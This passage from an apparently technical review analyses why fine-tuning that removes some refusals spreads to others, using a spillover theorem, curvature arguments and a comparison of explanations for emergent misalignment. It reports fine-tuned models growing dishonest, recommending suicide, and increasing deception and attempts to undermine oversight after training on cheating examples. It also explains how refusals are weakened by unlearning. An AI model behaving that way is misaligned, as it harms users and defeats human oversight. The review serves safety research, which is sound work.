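Let f(x; θ) be a model's output for input x when its weights are θ, and suppose fine-tuning changes the weights from θ₀ to θ₁. The spillover loss is half the average squared change in output on inputs that the training was not meant to affect:

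spillover loss = ½ · average of ‖f(x; θ₁) − f(x; θ₀)‖².

Any change counts, whether it makes the model better or worse.

The theorem also needs a measure of how far the fine-tuning examples and the other inputs depend on the same weights. Each example has gradients, which give the directions in which changing the weights alters its output. All the combinations of these gradients form the fine-tuning tangent space. When training makes only small changes, it moves the weights almost entirely within this space. For an untargeted input x, let Jₓv be the approximate change in output after a small weight change v. The tangent-space overlap, γ, is given by

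γ² = the smallest average of ‖Jₓv‖² for any v of length 1 in the tangent space.

If γ is large, every direction available to the training disturbs the untargeted outputs, whereas at least one direction leaves them unchanged if γ is zero.

The proof is short for a linear model, whose output is θ · x. Let r be the list of changes that fine-tuning must make to the outputs on its own examples. Let σ be the largest change in those outputs that a weight change of length 1 can produce. A weight change Δ that fits the examples must then have a length of at least ‖r‖/σ. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds the shortest Δ that fits, and this Δ lies in the tangent space. By the definition of γ, it changes the untargeted outputs by an average square of at least γ²‖Δ‖². Therefore

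spillover loss ≥ ½γ²‖Δ‖² ≥ ½(γ‖r‖/σ)².

The paper's own sketch leaves out the ½, but this doesn't affect the general theorem, which includes an unspecified constant anyway.

In a non-linear model, the gradients change as the weights move, so training can drift out of the original tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues show that the resulting errors shrink faster than the main effect as the required change gets smaller, so the same kind of lower limit holds for small enough updates.

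### Why small weight changes don't prevent it

Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the weights close to their original values. A linear model with two weights shows why this can fail. Suppose fine-tuning must raise the output on the input (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent adds (1, 0) to the weights. This is the smallest change that works, but it also raises the output on an untargeted input, (0.6, 0.8), by 0.6.

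Adding (1, −0.75) instead would have the same effect on the target input and none on the untargeted one, but that change has a length of 1.25. In this case, gradient descent finds the smallest change that has this effect on the target input, which has a length of 1 and causes spillover. It would find the longer change if the developer added the untargeted input to the training data with its original output, which is how a retain set works.

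The absolute size of the weight change doesn't matter either. If both inputs were 100 times larger, fine-tuning would need to change the weights by only 0.01, but the untargeted output would still rise by 0.6.

The theorem is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' finding that gentler training prevented most forgetting. It concerns the spillover that remains when training steps are already small. Large steps can also do damage that isn't needed to fit the new examples, and smaller steps avoid that damage.

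### Tests on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested their account on linear models, two-layer networks and a small network with one attention layer. They first trained each model on 5,000 inputs drawn from two populations. They then changed the correct answers for a few inputs from one population, fine-tuned the model on them and measured how much its outputs changed on inputs from the other. They varied how many of the six main directions of variation the populations shared.

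With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover in the linear model rose from 0.0026 when the populations shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In the attention network, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Penalising movement away from the original weights kept the attention network much closer to them, but spillover remained large when overlap was high.

They also tested whether spillover mainly affects inputs close to the fine-tuning examples. When they spread the second population over a wider area, its inputs were further from those examples on average, yet spillover increased. Distance therefore can't be the complete explanation, but the result is almost automatic for the linear model. Doubling an input doubles the change in its output, so more widely spread inputs will show more spillover.

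### How far the theorem reaches

These models are very different from a language model that has lost its refusals. The theorem assumes squared loss, while language models usually use a loss based on token probabilities. Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming their explanation in real language models will take a more detailed study.

The theorem also requires far fewer fine-tuning outputs than weights. A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position. Mushtaq and colleagues used 620 refusals to unlearn cybersecurity refusals in Mistral-7B. If each refusal were 100 tokens long and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, there would be about two billion outputs, not far below the model's seven billion weights.

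The limit weakens as the training data grow, because γ depends on the direction that disturbs the untargeted outputs least. More examples add more directions, and a single one that leaves those outputs unchanged brings γ to zero, even if most of the others cause a lot of spillover. The theorem therefore can't explain why unlearning the broad safety category did more damage than unlearning the narrower cybersecurity one.

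A large spillover loss also doesn't predict which way behaviour will change. The model could refuse less, refuse more or only change its wording.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from larger models in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on insecure code or risky financial advice, then compared how this shifted the activations for training and test prompts. The more a test prompt's original activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similar the two shifts were. Halfway through the network, overlap at the last token of the prompt explained 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the final layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%.

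This supports the idea that shared representations help a change spread, but the study covers only three combinations of model, training data and test questions, all from one model family. It also measures how similar the internal shifts were, and similar shifts do not always produce equally misaligned answers.

### Curvature as another route

Some researchers think spillover can occur even when training initially avoids the weights that matter for safety. If those weights occupy a small part of a very large space, most updates should miss them. For example, if 1,000 directions matter for safety in a model with seven billion weights, a random update would put only about one seven-millionth of its squared length into them.

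Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this calculation gives false reassurance because the path of training bends. An update may start at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss can gradually turn it towards them. Under their assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so

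loss of alignment ≥ constant × t⁴.

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply this minimum loss by 16, and a method that checks only the direction of the first update could miss most of the eventual damage.

The measured timing doesn't fit this account very well. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training. If the rise had followed t⁴ throughout, only about 1/4,000 of it would have appeared by then. The theorem could still hold, because it gives a minimum for early training and concerns the probability of good answers rather than compliance. But the timing suggests that ordinary instruction data affect refusals from the start, as they would if the tangent spaces overlapped.

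Curvature might matter more for tasks that seem unrelated to safety, such as mathematics. Springer and colleagues give mathematics as an example of a harmless task that can break safeguards, but in Cao and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on it weakened refusals in only one of the seven main models. If the curvature theory is right, its conditions must hold in some models but not others.

### Tokens that many prompts share

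Under the piggyback hypothesis, tokens shared by prompts on different subjects carry behaviour from one subject to another. If fine-tuning attaches a new behaviour to such a token, the behaviour could appear wherever the token does. Chat-template tokens are obvious candidates because they surround every request.

Cao and colleagues' results are compatible with this idea, since fine-tuning weakened the harmfulness reading at the template's last token. But the model's answer also begins there, so most explanations would predict a change at that position.

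*Conditional misalignment* reports that asking a retrained model to answer as Python code brought back a little of its misalignment. A prompt that shares features with the earlier training can therefore revive a behaviour.

The template can't be the whole explanation, because the spillover is uneven. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals in Mistral affected its safety refusals much more than its answers about social bias, even if prompts in all three subjects used the same template. Cybersecurity and safety must have something more specific in common, such as overlapping vocabulary or similar internal representations.

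Shared tokens might spread a behaviour to new subjects, but the training answers determine what that behaviour is. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no emergent misalignment.

One way to test the hypothesis is to change the shared tokens after fine-tuning while keeping the requests the same. If those tokens trigger the new behaviour, it should become less common on requests about other subjects. If it stays just as common, something else must be causing it to spread.

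### Comparing the explanations

The next table compares four explanations with the experiments.

| Explanation | Prediction | Results that fit | Results that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | A change spreads most to behaviours with similar internal representations | Cybersecurity unlearning in Mistral affected safety far more than social bias | Safety unlearning affected cybersecurity much more than the reverse |
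| One-sided data | Adding warranted refusals stops the spread | Replay kept harmful compliance below 10% through three later tasks | Mathematics and medical exam data rarely weakened refusals, despite containing none |
| Return to pretraining | Behaviour moves back to the baseline and stops there | Unsafe training quickly returned models to their baseline safety scores | Insecure code made some base models misaligned |
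| Change of persona | Many traits change together, in keeping with a different character | GPT-4o trained on insecure code became much less honest but still refused harmful requests | Compliance training made GPT-4o recommend suicide but did not make it generally malicious |

Shared weights and one-sided data explain the spread better together than separately. Mathematics problems are as one-sided as general instructions, since neither contains examples of when to refuse. Yet in Cao and colleagues' study, general instructions weakened refusals far more often. A plausible reason is that training on general instructions makes the model practise the kind of response that competes with a refusal, while training on mathematics problems mostly doesn't. If so, the lack of refusals in the data would matter only when training also changes the weights that produce refusals.

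Shared weights can also explain side effects that occur without any training data. Deleting a direction that other behaviours also depend on could make one model more confident and another less so, as in Fafuła's experiment. But because the explanation fits either result, it is hard to disprove unless researchers first measure the overlap and then predict the side effects.

The idea of a return to pretraining leads to a clearer prediction, that the model's other behaviour should return along with its safety score. Ji and colleagues define the reversal of alignment as bringing a model close to its original state with much less data than the alignment used. By that definition, matching one safety score is not enough. Huang and colleagues found that models with baseline safety scores still assigned higher probabilities to the safe answers they had learned, so the reversal was incomplete.

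Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions more directly. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the harmlessness scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from those of their pretrained versions. The average correlation between the two sets of scores across questions was 0.30, so one explained only about 9% of the variation in the other. The comparison is imperfect because a pretrained model isn't trained to follow instructions, and some of the difference may come from how it handles questions. Still, if the misaligned models had simply returned to their pretrained behavior, the scores should have matched much more closely.

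The persona account explains malicious answers to harmless questions better than the others do, and the steering experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Vetter and colleagues support it. But it has trouble explaining a result from Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions and still found broad misalignment, though less than with the lowest-rated answers. It isn't obvious why highly rated chemistry answers would evoke a villainous character. The human-written text may instead have disrupted the models, as it seems to have done in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

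It is also unclear how many personas the account needs. Wang and colleagues found that training on real examples of cheating at programming tasks increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight, without causing broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which bad behaviours they showed. If each pattern of behaviour has its own persona, the account can fit almost any result after the fact. It would be stronger if researchers could use the features that become more active during training to predict which behaviours will get worse.

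Shared weights combined with one-sided data are the best-supported explanation for why removing some refusals removes others. They explain why refusals in related subjects often disappear together, and why adding examples of warranted refusals usually helps. A change of persona becomes a more likely explanation when the training answers are harmful, or when the model begins to suggest harm that nobody asked for.

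These explanations all leave out the length of the training answers, which misled Rao and colleagues at first. Some differences that researchers attribute to personas or pretraining could also come from the form of the answers, and only experiments that match the form can rule this out.
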